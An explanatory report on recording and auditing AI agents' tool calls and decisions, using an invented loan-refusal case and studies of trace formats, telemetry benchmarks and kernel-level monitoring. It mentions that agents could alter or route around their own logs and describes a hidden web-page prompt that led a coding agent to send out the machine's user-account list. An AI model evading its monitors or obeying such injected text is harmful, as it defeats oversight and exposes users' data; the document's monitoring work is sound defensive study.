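# Observability of AI agents: recording and reading their tool use and decisions, and using the records to show compliance

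## What an agent's records contain and who uses them

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out through a tool such as a database query or an email system, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Companies use agents for work such as customer support, IT operations and coding. Observability is the ability to work out from records what an agent did, what information it acted on and whose authority it acted under.

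*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) made an early case for activity logs, which record some of an agent's inputs and outputs so that auditors and incident investigators can trace a harm to its source. Either the company that deploys the agent or the company that supplies a tool can keep these logs. The deployer can better see how the tool affects the agent's overall behaviour, while the supplier can better see what the tool itself did.

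These records are good evidence of what an agent did but poor evidence of why. When an agent queries a database, the software that runs the query can log it. The only record of the agent's reason is whatever explanation the model writes, which can differ from the actual cause.

### The agent loop

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles the model's input: standing instructions, a list of the available tools with the arguments each accepts, notes on permissions and the working environment, and finally the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments.

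The model can output a call but cannot run the operation itself. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, the customer's own code normally runs the operation and returns the result. The harness adds the call and its result to the input and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns an answer instead of a call. A run is one execution of this loop on one task, from request to final output.

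Nearly everything passes through the harness, which makes record-keeping convenient. Codex gives each tool call an identifier and attaches the same identifier to the result, so a reader can match them later. The harness also holds the growing list of messages, calls and results that it sends to the model at each step.

These records have gaps. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long run approaches that limit, Codex replaces the list with a shorter one, part of which is encrypted and unreadable to the customer. Some tools also run outside the customer's harness. For example, Anthropic runs web search on its own servers, where one request can trigger several searches before any response comes back. The customer can log what Anthropic returns about those searches but can't observe them independently.

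Many agents also keep notes between runs. Anthropic's memory tool stores these notes as files, and the model makes a tool call when it needs to read one. The customer's application executes the file operations, so the customer can log them.

### An invented example: application A-1042

Suppose a lender uses an agent to decide applications for small loans. The harness gives the model four tools. `get_application` reads an application, `get_credit_report` fetches the credit report for a customer reference, `search_policy` searches the lending rules, and `record_decision` writes an approval or refusal into the lender's system. The harness also keeps notes from earlier runs and puts the relevant ones into the model's input.

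Application A-1042 belongs to customer C-71. When it came in, a clerk typed the wrong reference, C-77, which belongs to somebody else. The agent ran an early check for missing documents and saved C-77 in its notes. The next day the clerk corrected the application, but nobody corrected the note. A week later the agent runs again to decide the application, with the old note in its input:

| Step | Tool call | Result |
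|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_application`: A-1042 | Application details, customer reference C-71 |
| 2 | `get_credit_report`: C-77 | Credit report for C-77, with an unpaid default eight months ago |
| 3 | `search_policy`: "recent default" | Rule: refuse if there is a default within the past 12 months |
| 4 | `record_decision`: A-1042, refuse | Decision saved |

The model then writes in its final message that the application is refused because the applicant's credit report shows a default within the past year, but customer C-71 has never defaulted.

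All four tools worked. The model found the right rule and applied it correctly, but to the wrong person's report. Its explanation is fluent but false, and it omits the note.

The mistake is plausible even though the correct reference was in the result of the first call. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) gave agents tasks that depended on a fact from an earlier session, and in the hardest version the fact had since changed. One kind of memory searched old notes for similar text, so it tended to give the model both the old and new values without marking which was newer. In 55 test episodes the retrieved text contained the latest value, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. The model was gpt-4.1-mini, which is small and old, but a spot-check with the newer Claude Sonnet 5 reproduced the pattern. Memories that overwrite the old value did much better on changed facts,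 with success rates of 70 to 100%, so a lender could avoid much of this problem by using one.

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a subtler case, in which a later remark makes a memory obsolete without contradicting it. For example, a user who once lived in Seattle might mention setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. The best model tested, from those available in spring 2026, handled 55.2% of the queries correctly. The conversations were about everyday life rather than loan files, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a lender's agent would make this mistake, but it suggests that agents can't yet be relied on to discard their own outdated notes.

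*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. Here, the note about C-77 explains why the agent fetched that report but does not justify the refusal.

### Logs, spans, traces and metrics

Telemetry is the raw data that a running system emits. The usual terms for it come from conventional software. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, the project behind a widely used open standard, defines the basic ones.

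A log is a time-stamped message, such as "10:42:07 get_credit_report succeeded". Logs are easy to produce, but on their own they usually lack context, such as which operation made the call. A span is the record of one timed operation, typically a model call or a tool call for an agent, and it provides this context by linking to the operation that started it. A trace is the linked set of spans from one run. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the share of tool calls that failed today or the number of refusals per week.

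The trace of the A-1042 run would have one span for the whole run and, beneath it, five for model calls and four for tool calls. The fifth model call produced the final message. Each span holds at least a name, a start and end time, and a status. Recording the text of prompts, outputs, arguments and results is a separate decision, known as content capture. Without content capture, the trace looks the same as that of a correct refusal, with the same four tools called successfully in the same order. With it, a reader can see that step 1 returned C-71 and step 2 sent C-77. To find out where C-77 came from, the reader also needs a record of the note that the harness put into the input.

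Telemetry is the recorded data, and observability is the ability to answer questions from it. A company can collect a great deal of telemetry and still be able to answer very few questions with it. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, suggest a simple test, which is whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone, including its inputs, the context the agent retrieved, its tool calls, its output and any human intervention. They surveyed research on trading agents and found no study that recorded everything needed to pass this test.

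### Why ordinary software logs are not enough

Financial firms have long kept records of automated decisions, but agents meet none of the assumptions that Ren and colleagues identify in the existing rules for those records. The rules assume that somebody has written down the system's logic, that its state is in the firm's own books, and that it does the same thing on the same inputs until the firm changes it.

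In a conventional loan system, an auditor can open the code and find the line that compares the date of a default with the 12-month limit. An agent has no such line because its behaviour comes from the model's training and the text in its input, so it can make a bad decision without triggering an error. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes two such failures. In one, a patient asks a scheduling agent to keep an existing appointment until it has confirmed a new one, but the agent cancels first and then can't find a slot. In the other, an expenses agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and pays the claim. Every call in both cases can return a success code, so a conventional monitor that looks for errors and odd timings would flag neither.

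Agents also don't reliably repeat their behaviour. Engineers debug ordinary software by giving it the same input and watching it fail again, but identical inputs to an agent produce a distribution of behaviours, according to Steinder and Franke (2026) in *Towards an Agent Operating System*. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured this variation by having six models attempt each of 19 tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs in all. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

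Yagubyan compared the runs in pairs. The order of tools scored 0.87 on average, where 1 means identical. This score is the number of edits needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence and subtracted from 1. Arguments averaged 0.69, measured as the number of name-and-value pairs two runs shared at a given step, divided by the number of distinct pairs across both. The final texts were identical less than 5% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and ran at a setting that allows a fair amount of randomness, so agents that are newer or run with less randomness may well be more consistent.

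Yagubyan found that differences in the choice and order of tools predicted failure, but differences in arguments did not. Much of the variation in arguments was trivial, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. Ignoring differences in arguments would still be a bad rule for the lender, because the A-1042 run calls the right tools in the right order and its only error is one wrong digit in an argument.

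The lack of repeatability also means that the agent might approve the application if the lender runs it again. To tell the customer what the agent did on the day, the lender needs the original record, because a new run only shows what the agent can do with those inputs.

The notes an agent keeps in memory persist between runs and shape later decisions, but often nobody checks them. A conventional system keeps its state in databases that the firm checks and reconciles. The error in A-1042 entered the agent's notes a week before the refusal, during a run with a different purpose, so the trace of the refusal shows the error's effect but not its origin.

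Many companies rent the model itself from a vendor and reach it over the internet. The vendor can change the model, or how its servers run it, without any action by the customer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse for some users in August and September 2025. One bug sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, a share that rose to 16% in the worst hour. Another was so erratic that the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

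The harness can change as well. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning in some sessions, and a new instruction to be brief. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause of the bug. In both episodes the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal user feedback, and a customer who recorded only the model's name would have had no record of the change.

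### Who reads the records

The engineer who monitors an agent checks many runs, largely through metrics, to see whether it is still working properly. The problem in run A-1042 would probably not show up in the metrics, because the run had no errors and a normal length. If stale notes caused hundreds of wrong refusals, the refusal rate might change enough for the engineer to notice.

An investigator starts from one bad outcome, which here would be a complaint from customer C-71, and asks what happened and where it began. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what an investigator needs: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. They argue that public incident reports can't supply this. Reporting to the public databases is voluntary, and companies tend to leave out sensitive material such as the model's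 written reasoning, which the investigator may particularly want to see.

Auditors and regulators are outside the team that runs the agent, so they have less reason to trust what the team tells them. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists their questions as what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. It calls a system auditable if the system keeps enough trustworthy evidence to answer them. An auditor of the lender might want to check compliance with a rule that every decision must be based on the applicant's own credit report. If the log shows that the agent fetched a report but not whose it was, the auditor can't tell whether the lender complied.

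These people need different records. The engineer can do a lot with numbers and a sample of runs. The investigator needs the full text of one particular run, and nobody knows in advance which one it will be. The auditor may come years later and want assurance that nobody has edited the files. Storing all these records costs money, and the text that would explain what happened with application A-1042 includes the credit history of C-77, an unrelated customer. Anthropic faced a similar conflict in 2025, when its privacy controls slowed the search for bugs by keeping engineers from looking at many of the conversations that had gone wrong.

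## Choosing what to record

Names, times and status codes are the easiest things to log about an agent, but for run A-1042 they look the same as for a correct refusal. A lender will do better to start from the questions people will later ask about a decision, then choose the fields that would answer them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues for doing this early. For example, nobody can audit the claim that an agent uses only the applicant's own credit report unless somebody has fixed the policy, the scope, the records and the rule for judging them before the check begins.

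### From questions to fields

A decision record is everything a company stores about one decision. The fields below are based on questions that an engineer, investigator or auditor might ask. The entries for A-1042 are fictional, like the rest of the example.

| Question | Field | Entry for A-1042 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decision is this? | Identifiers | Application A-1042, with the run's identifier and its start and end times | Harness |
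| What software was running? | Configuration | Model and harness versions, settings, standing instructions, definitions of the four tools | Harness |
| What text did the model receive? | Inputs | Full text sent at each of the five model calls, including the application (C-71) and the old note (C-77) | Harness |
| Where did that information come from? | Provenance | C-77: a note from the document check a week earlier, copied from the uncorrected application. C-71: the corrected application | Harness and memory store |
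| What did the model propose? | Proposed calls | Four calls with their arguments, including `get_credit_report` for C-77 | Harness |
| What permitted it? | Authorization | Standing permission to fetch credit reports and decide small loans, with no check that a report belongs to the applicant | Permission settings |
| Which rule applied? | Policy | Refuse if there is a default within the past 12 months, with the version of the rules | Policy database |
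| What ran, and what came back? | Execution | Four successful calls, including a report for C-77 with a default eight months ago | Tools |
| What reason did the model give? | Stated reasoning | The applicant's credit report shows a default within the past year | Model |
| Did a person intervene? | Human intervention | Nobody reviewed the refusal | Harness |
| What changed? | Outcome | Refusal saved for A-1042 | Lender's system |

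This record is enough to find the error. The application contains C-71, but the call contains C-77, which the provenance entry traces to an old note. The stated reason is the only entry that relies on the model's own account, and it is the only false one.

The provenance entry involves some inference. The harness can observe that the note was in the model's input, but not that the model took C-77 from it. Ren and colleagues suggest marking every such link as observed, declared or inferred, so that a reader knows how far to trust it.

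*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a similar record with eight fields: the proposed action, the policy checks on it, any human approval, what ran, what changed, and three kinds of provenance (for the information the agent used, the code it ran on, and any agent that delegated the task).

The proposed call, the permission and the execution should have separate entries because, although they usually agree, they sometimes differ. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that approves or denies each tool call and stores its decision before it answers. Shaw sent it 155,946 requests while crashing, freezing and slowing its components. In 287 cases the service stored a decision but the client never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. A client set to refuse calls when it gets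 no answer in time would not have run any of these, so a stored approval doesn't prove that the call ran.

The authorization field also needs more detail than a yes or no. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* requires the authorization to cover the arguments of a call as well as the tool. The lender's agent had permission to use `get_credit_report`, and a log of that permission would make step 2 look fine. Permission to fetch the report of the customer named in application A-1042 would not have covered C-77.

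Designers disagree about whether to record the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave it out because its form varies between models and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and a vendor's contract may forbid logging it. These are good reasons not to make it the basis of the record, but the lender should still keep whatever explanation the model returns, labelled as the model's own account. The final message in A-1042, for example, is false, but it would still lead an investigator to check the credit report rather than the lending rule.

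### Testing which fields matter

Such a table is easy to draw up, but it's less clear which rows a company could drop. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested this using a fault much like the one in A-1042.

In each simulated run, a chain of components updates one ticket, document or order. An early step chooses a reference to the item, such as an alias or a version label. In a faulty run, the test software swaps in a valid reference to the wrong item at one step. Nothing looks wrong at first, but some steps later another component looks up the reference and successfully updates the wrong item. A final check then reports the mismatch.

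The main set has 312 runs, of which 96 are clean and 216 are faulty. The faulty runs form 108 pairs. Both runs in a pair have the same task and ending, but the fault begins at a different step in each. In 72 of the faulty runs, the reference is out of date, as it was in the lender's notes.

Zhu and Pu gave the runs to five models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max. Each model had to decide whether a run contained a fault and, if so, pick the step where it began. The models saw every run in six versions, or views, with different fields removed, so differences in results between views come from the fields, not the runs.

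The score for detecting faults is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that are faulty) and recall (the share of faulty runs that the model flags). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. Since 69% of these runs are faulty, a model that flagged every run would already score about 82%.

| View | What it keeps | Detection F1 | Correct origin step |
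|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything except the answers | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Metadata | Names, types, status, links between steps, tool arguments | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| OpenTelemetry- and OpenInference-compatible (two views) | Generic fields that map directly onto each standard | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Content-redacted | Names, types, status and links, with the content blanked out | 78.9–100% | At most 0.5% |
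| Structural | Step numbers, types, status and links | 82.7–100% | 0% |

(OpenInference is a set of conventions that adds AI-specific fields to OpenTelemetry.)

A company could have telemetry that catches nearly every failure in this test but almost never shows where one began. With the metadata view, 97.9% of the models' answers mistakenly named the update to the wrong item, where the damage became visible. The equivalent mistake in A-1042 would be to blame `record_decision`.

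The detection scores overstate how well the thin views would work for the lender, because every simulated run ends with a check that compares the result with the correct one, and the lender has no such check. All four calls in A-1042 succeeded, so a lender with only names and status codes would probably miss the failure.

### Removing one kind of evidence at a time

Zhu and Pu then sorted the fields into seven groups and removed one group at a time, using 144 of the faulty runs. The groups were identity (which component acted), decision content (which reference it chose), provenance (what each reference pointed to, and the retrieved documents), links between steps, tool inputs and state, the final check's expected and actual values, and error status.

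Without the decision content, every model's accuracy in naming the origin step fell to zero. The test's design guarantees part of this drop, because removing the chosen reference makes the two runs in a pair identical, and no reader could then average better than 50%. The models did worse than that because 98.1% of their answers named the later step that looked up the reference.

Removing provenance from the full record lowered accuracy from a range of 40.3–100% to 9.0–66.0%. The models never found the origin when they had only tool inputs and state, the final check and the error status, which detail how a run ended but not the choice that caused that ending.

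Removing some parts of the record improved accuracy. When the record contained only identity, decision content, provenance and the final check, all five models scored between 86.1% and 100%. With the full record, the lowest score was 40.3%, from Qwen 3.7 Max. Removing only tool inputs and state left four of the five models at least as accurate as before.

The lender still needs to log tool arguments. The simulated runs store the chosen reference in its own field, and their tool arguments show only the later effects of that choice, but an ordinary agent has no such field. When the model in A-1042 chose C-77, the choice appeared as the argument to `get_credit_report`.

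### When the records fit two explanations

A careful reader should admit when a record lacks the evidence needed to decide. To test this, Zhu and Pu took 72 pairs of faulty runs and hid enough fields to make the two runs in each pair identical, byte for byte, even though their faults began at different steps. The only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient, and the instructions required that answer in such cases.

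When very few fields were left, no model named an origin. But when Zhu and Pu kept as many fields as they could without making the two runs distinguishable, models named a single origin that the record could not establish. Claude Opus 5 did this in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them.

A stricter prompt, with an instruction to rule out other origins before answering, cut the rates to 0% for Claude Opus 5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.9% for GPT-5.5, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max stayed at 100%. It also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline more often when the evidence was sufficient, in 34.0% of cases instead of 24.3%.

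If a company plans to have models read its records, each record should mark a missing field as missing instead of leaving it out. A long trace with one crucial field missing looks complete, and some models will produce a confident answer from it. An investigator of A-1042 who sees "source of C-77: not recorded" knows that the record can't show where C-77 came from.

### How far the results carry

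All the main results come from one fault generator. Zhu and Pu got the same pattern when they repeated the test on 216 new runs, but those came from the same generator. They also tested a different fault, in which a component accepts evidence that it should have reconciled first. GPT-5.6 Sol found the fault's origin in 92% of 25 faulty runs when it had the full record, and in none when the record lacked the decision content. This is encouraging, but the test was small and used only one model.

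Zhu and Pu built the compatible views from only the generic fields that map directly onto each standard, and in this data the two views contain the same fields. A company can follow OpenTelemetry and also switch on content capture, so the near-zero scores apply to telemetry limited to those generic fields, not to OpenTelemetry itself.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 runs that failed without planted errors, from three agent systems working on general assistant and coding tasks. Experts marked the step that decided each failure. Zhu and Pu tested their five models on 218 of these runs. The models found the right step in 9.6 to 24.3% of runs when the content was present, though with long requests shortened, and in none when it was blanked out. Real failures look much harder to trace than the synthetic ones, even with good records.

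Chen and colleagues tested how much particular fields help in diagnosing failures. A diagnostic agent with the complete record found the deciding step in 30% of failures. Without the text that each agent had received, it found 19%, and without the configuration either, 17%. They also reviewed 184 failures in an older collection that keeps only what the agents wrote, and judged that developers could not reliably trace at least 21% of them. The lender's old note is in the text the model received, so a log of outputs alone would not contain it.

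### What existing trace formats preserve

A company that buys agent software may assume the vendor's traces already cover all this. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) checked worked examples in six trace formats for seven kinds of evidence. The formats were those of Amazon's Bedrock Agents, LangSmith, Anthropic's tool-use messages, OpenAI's Agents SDK, OpenTelemetry as Google's agent platform exports it, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects agents to tools and data on servers.

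| Evidence | Complete in | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 6 of 6 | None |
| Inputs | 5 of 6 | Partial in MCP |
| Identity of the operator | 5 of 6 | Missing in MCP |
| Scope of authorization | 5 of 6 | Missing in OpenTelemetry |
| Policy applied | 3 of 6 | Missing in Anthropic, OpenTelemetry and MCP |
| State after the action | 3 of 6 | Partial in MCP, missing in LangSmith and OpenTelemetry |
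| Model's reasoning | 0 of 6 | Not open to inspection in any |

Solozobov scored complete evidence as 1, partial evidence as 0.5 and anything else as 0, then averaged the seven scores for each format. Bedrock and OpenAI scored 85.7%, LangSmith and Anthropic 71.4%, and OpenTelemetry and MCP 42.9%. No format could score above 85.7% because none got any credit for reasoning. This is partly because the schema counts only the model's own deliberation as reasoning and excludes events that show how a system routed a task or picked a tool.

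These numbers are no basis for choosing a vendor, and Solozobov doesn't offer them as a ranking. The pilot used one example of each format, written by hand to demonstrate the software. Solozobov was the only annotator and had also designed the schema. The Bedrock example got its mark for policy only because it includes a step that names a refund policy. The pilot does show that a trace can preserve every action and still omit the policy or authorization behind it. A lender could run the same check on a handful of its own traces.

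### What studies of trading agents record

Researchers who build agents don't record much more. Ren and colleagues went through the research on trading agents and noted which of ten signals each study kept as evidence. From most to least common, the signals are:

1. the agent's reasoning and stated confidence
2. time-stamped inputs
3. the model's version and configuration
4. messages between agents
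5. evaluation over time, as outcomes arrive
6. changes to the agent's state and memory
7. the link from each order to the intent or authorization behind it
8. human intervention
9. external records, such as a broker's statement
10. replay on identical inputs, to see whether the decision repeats

The agent's own explanation comes first on this list, although it is the signal an auditor can trust least. The lender would most need the record of memory changes, which comes sixth.

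Ren and colleagues' reconstruction test requires five of these signals: inputs with their times, the agent's reasoning, the intent behind each order, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. No study passed, and the closest had three. One of these was Alpha Arena, a contest in which models traded real money. It kept inputs, reasoning and the link from each order to its justification, but not the model's version and settings or any human intervention.

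The coding is provisional. One person did it, often from summaries instead of full papers. The rules are strict, so a study that only names its model doesn't count as recording the version. The survey also covers research projects, which have little reason to log a manager's approval. Trading firms may keep better or worse records than the researchers do.

### The case for recording less

Added processing time and storage are the weakest reasons to leave something out of the record. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) reports that tracing added 0.1% to the time each request took and that traces averaged 4.6 MB per request. A lender that handled 1,000 applications a day and stored that much for each would accumulate about 1.7 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard disk.

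Much of what agents store is also repetition. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) ran eight agent frameworks on the same tasks. Among those that saved data and answered every question correctly, the largest store was 15.7 times the size of the smallest. Some frameworks save the whole conversation again at every step. When the researchers stored each repeated block only once, the data shrank by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7, and they could reconstruct the history just as well.

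An agent is slower if it must wait for the record to be written before each action. In Shaw's tests, writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load, and a laptop could record a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer. A very busy agent might reach that limit, but one that decides small loans won't.

Privacy is a much better argument for recording less. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested five older models and found that in over 65% of scenarios, sensitive data reached tool inputs or logs but did not appear in the answer to the user. The more content a company records, the more of this data it holds.

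However, simply deleting names and numbers works badly. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, simulated workflows with various faults, including some that returned the wrong customer's records. They gave a repair program either the raw trace or a copy from which a standard filter had removed e-mail addresses and account keys. The program produced correct output in all 210 faulty runs with the raw trace, but in only 140 with the filtered copy, because it could no longer match records to customers. The filter didn't protect the customers much either. It missed encoded copies of their details, and a matching program still identified the right customer in 225 of 240 runs.

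Xu and colleagues got better results by storing the outcome of a comparison, such as "none of these records belong to the requested customer". The repair program again fixed all 210 runs, and the matching program identified nobody. Someone who already knew how many records each customer had could still identify the customer in 97 of the 240 runs, until the researchers removed certain counts as well.

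For A-1042 the equivalent field would be "credit report belongs to applicant: no". It would show the error without identifying either customer, so the lender could share it widely. But somebody has to think of the comparison in advance, and this field would not lead an investigator to the old note. It would work better as an addition to the full record than as a replacement for it.

The last argument is that extra fields add noise, and the improvement Zhu and Pu saw when they removed fields gives it some support. But a company can filter out fields when it reads a record, and it can't recover a field it never stored. Storing information in separate fields makes filtering easier. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched synthetic logs for events in which a safety rule had intervened, every result from a search of structured fields was relevant, compared with 1.3% of the results from a plain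 text search.

The lender needs to save the content of every write to the agent's memory, whatever the run was for. The agent added C-77 to its notes during a routine check for missing documents, which did not end in a decision. If the lender had saved full content only for runs that ended in a decision, and metadata for the rest, it would not have saved the content of that note.

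## Capturing tool calls and model calls

When the lender's agent fetches a credit report, up to four pieces of software handle the request, and each can record it. The harness receives the model's tool call and starts the tool. A gateway, if the lender runs one, relays the request across the network. The operating system starts any programs the tool needs and opens its connections, and the credit bureau's server answers. None of the four can supply every field of a decision record.

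| Capture point | What it can record | What it misses | Can the agent prevent or alter the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code inside the harness | The model's full input and output, notes from memory, proposed calls, results, approvals | What a tool does after it starts, such as launching another program | Yes, if it can run commands or edit files on the harness's machine |
| Gateway | Model and tool calls that pass through it, with arguments, results and times | Local tools, the harness's internal steps, calls that take another route | Not directly, but it may find another route |
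| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections and, with extra probes, the text of model calls | Work on other machines, and the business meaning of an event | Only with administrator rights |
| Receiving system's log | What arrived, under whose credentials, and what changed | The reason for the request and, usually, which run it came from | Rarely, because somebody else runs the system |

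The agent always has some influence over the content, because the model writes the arguments. If the arguments specify C-77, all four will record a request for C-77.

### Inside the harness and at the gateway

The harness is the natural place to start because it holds everything the model receives, including the old note. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a package that adds logging to a Python agent without changing the agent's own code. The package replaces each of the agent's public functions with a wrapper, which logs that the function has started, runs the original, and then logs a summary of the result and the time taken. If the original raises an error, the wrapper logs the error and passes it on.

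AgentTrace sorts its records into three "surfaces". The operational surface covers the agent's function calls. The cognitive surface covers prompts, the model's answers, and any reasoning text that the model marks off from its answer. The contextual surface covers traffic with outside systems such as databases, websites and files. The package captures this traffic by patching the common libraries that agents use to reach those systems. Records on all three surfaces share trace identifiers, so a reader can go from a piece of reasoning to the database query that followed it.

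The design has two problems for a lender. First, the wrapper logs summaries of arguments and results, and a summary such as "one argument, text" would not show the wrong digit in C-77. Second, the agent keeps running when logging fails. That is sensible for a chatbot, but a lender's agent could refuse a loan and leave no record. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as low without measuring it. The very low overhead in the XPerf benchmarks makes their claim plausible.

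Logging code in the harness also records only the calls that someone has wrapped. If a tool starts a script and the script downloads a file, the harness may log only one successful tool call. This gap hardly affects the lender's agent, which has four narrow tools and can't run scripts. It affects a coding agent more, because that agent runs many commands. If the coding agent runs under the same user account as the harness, it may also be able to edit the log.

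A gateway avoids some of this because it runs as a separate service, and it can record the traffic of many agents in one place. But even TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, doesn't present it as sufficient. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, on the company's site, that planning, retrieval and tools inside the application must be recorded separately, as must calls that bypass the gateway.

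For A-1042, a gateway on the route to the credit bureau would record the request for C-77. If model calls also went through the gateway, it would have the text of the old note too, since the harness includes that note in the model's input. It would have no record of which file the note came from or when the agent wrote it.

### Recording from the operating system

An agent can avoid a wrapper or a gateway more easily than it can avoid the operating system, which handles every file it opens and every program it starts. But the operating system's records are nearly meaningless on their own. They might show that a process opened a file and connected to a server, without showing what the agent was trying to do.

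*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines these records with the agent's conversation with its model. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One program attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt the agent's network traffic, and copies the text of model calls while it is unencrypted. Another records new processes, opened files and network connections, and keeps only those that belong to the agent or programs it started.

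AgentSight then joins the two streams using three clues:

- **Ancestry:** the agent's process, or one of its descendants, performed the action.
- **Timing:** the action came shortly after a model response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching text:** a filename, web address or command in the response also appears in the action.

Finally, a second model reads the joined trace and judges whether the behaviour looks suspicious.

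Ancestry is solid evidence that the agent's software did something. Matching an action to a model response by timing is a guess, and when an agent does several things at once, an action can easily fall within the window of the wrong response. Zheng and colleagues' claim that the clues "definitively establish causal relationships" is therefore too strong.

They measured the overhead on three tasks with Claude Code, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without:

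| Task | Without | With | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compile a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average overhead is 2.9%. This is a rough figure because there were so few runs, and a model's response time can easily vary by a second between runs. The whole difference on the code-writing task was 1.1 seconds. Still, the overhead is probably small enough for most uses.

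In the first of three case studies, Zheng and colleagues told a coding agent to build a project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt got the agent to read the machine's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server by presenting this as part of the build. AgentSight captured 521 events, merged them into 37, and passed them to the second model, which flagged an attack. This case is the best argument for recording at this level, since a harness log might show only that a command succeeded.

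The second case was an agent that kept repeating a web search with the same faulty arguments. AgentSight found the loop, but an ordinary harness log would have shown it as well. In the third case, six coding agents worked on one project and sometimes delayed each other by locking files that others needed. The trace of 3,153 events showed those delays. The cases show what the method can catch, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the second model raises false alarms on normal runs, so it's unclear whether its alerts would be reliable enough for a company to use.

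A more conventional version of the idea is now ready for production. OpenTelemetry announced version 1.0.0 of its own eBPF tool on October 30, 2026. According to OpenTelemetry, the tool can trace calls to OpenAI, Anthropic and several other model vendors, as well as MCP traffic, without changes to the application. It needs Linux and either full administrator rights or a specific set of powerful permissions. It can't always recover details specific to the application, so the lender would still need code in the harness to record that a call belonged to loan application A-1042.

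### The receiving system's own log

The credit bureau and the lender's own database also keep logs, which are the best evidence for some questions. The harness can record that it sent a refusal, but the database can show whether the refusal arrived and what it changed. If the harness crashes before writing its own record, the database may hold the only trace of the decision.

These logs contain almost nothing about the reason for a request. The bureau's log might show that the lender asked for C-77 at 10:42, but if all of the lender's software uses one account, it won't show that an agent made the request. An investigator would have to match the two records by time, which gets difficult when many runs overlap. It's much better for the harness to send an identifier with each call and for the receiving system to store it.

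### OpenTelemetry's names for agent operations

Records from different software are much easier to combine if they use the same names. OpenTelemetry publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for operations and their attributes. Three operations cover most of what an agent does: `invoke_agent` is a request to an agent to do a task, `chat` is one call to a model, and `execute_tool` is one execution of a tool. In a trace, the `invoke_agent` span normally contains the `chat` and `execute_tool` spans.

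The main attributes come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and its companion page, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. The two attributes for tool arguments and results come from *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a May 2026 guide by the database company Greptime.

| Attribute | Content | When to record it |
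|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | The kind of operation | Always |
| `gen_ai.agent.version` | The agent's version | When available |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | The model the harness asked for | When available |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | The model that answered | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | Length of the input, in tokens (short pieces of text) | Recommended |
| `error.type` | The kind of error | If the operation failed |
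| `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Text sent to and from the model | Only if the company opts in |
| `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | The tools the model could choose from | Only if the company opts in |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | What the tool received and returned | Only if privacy policy allows |

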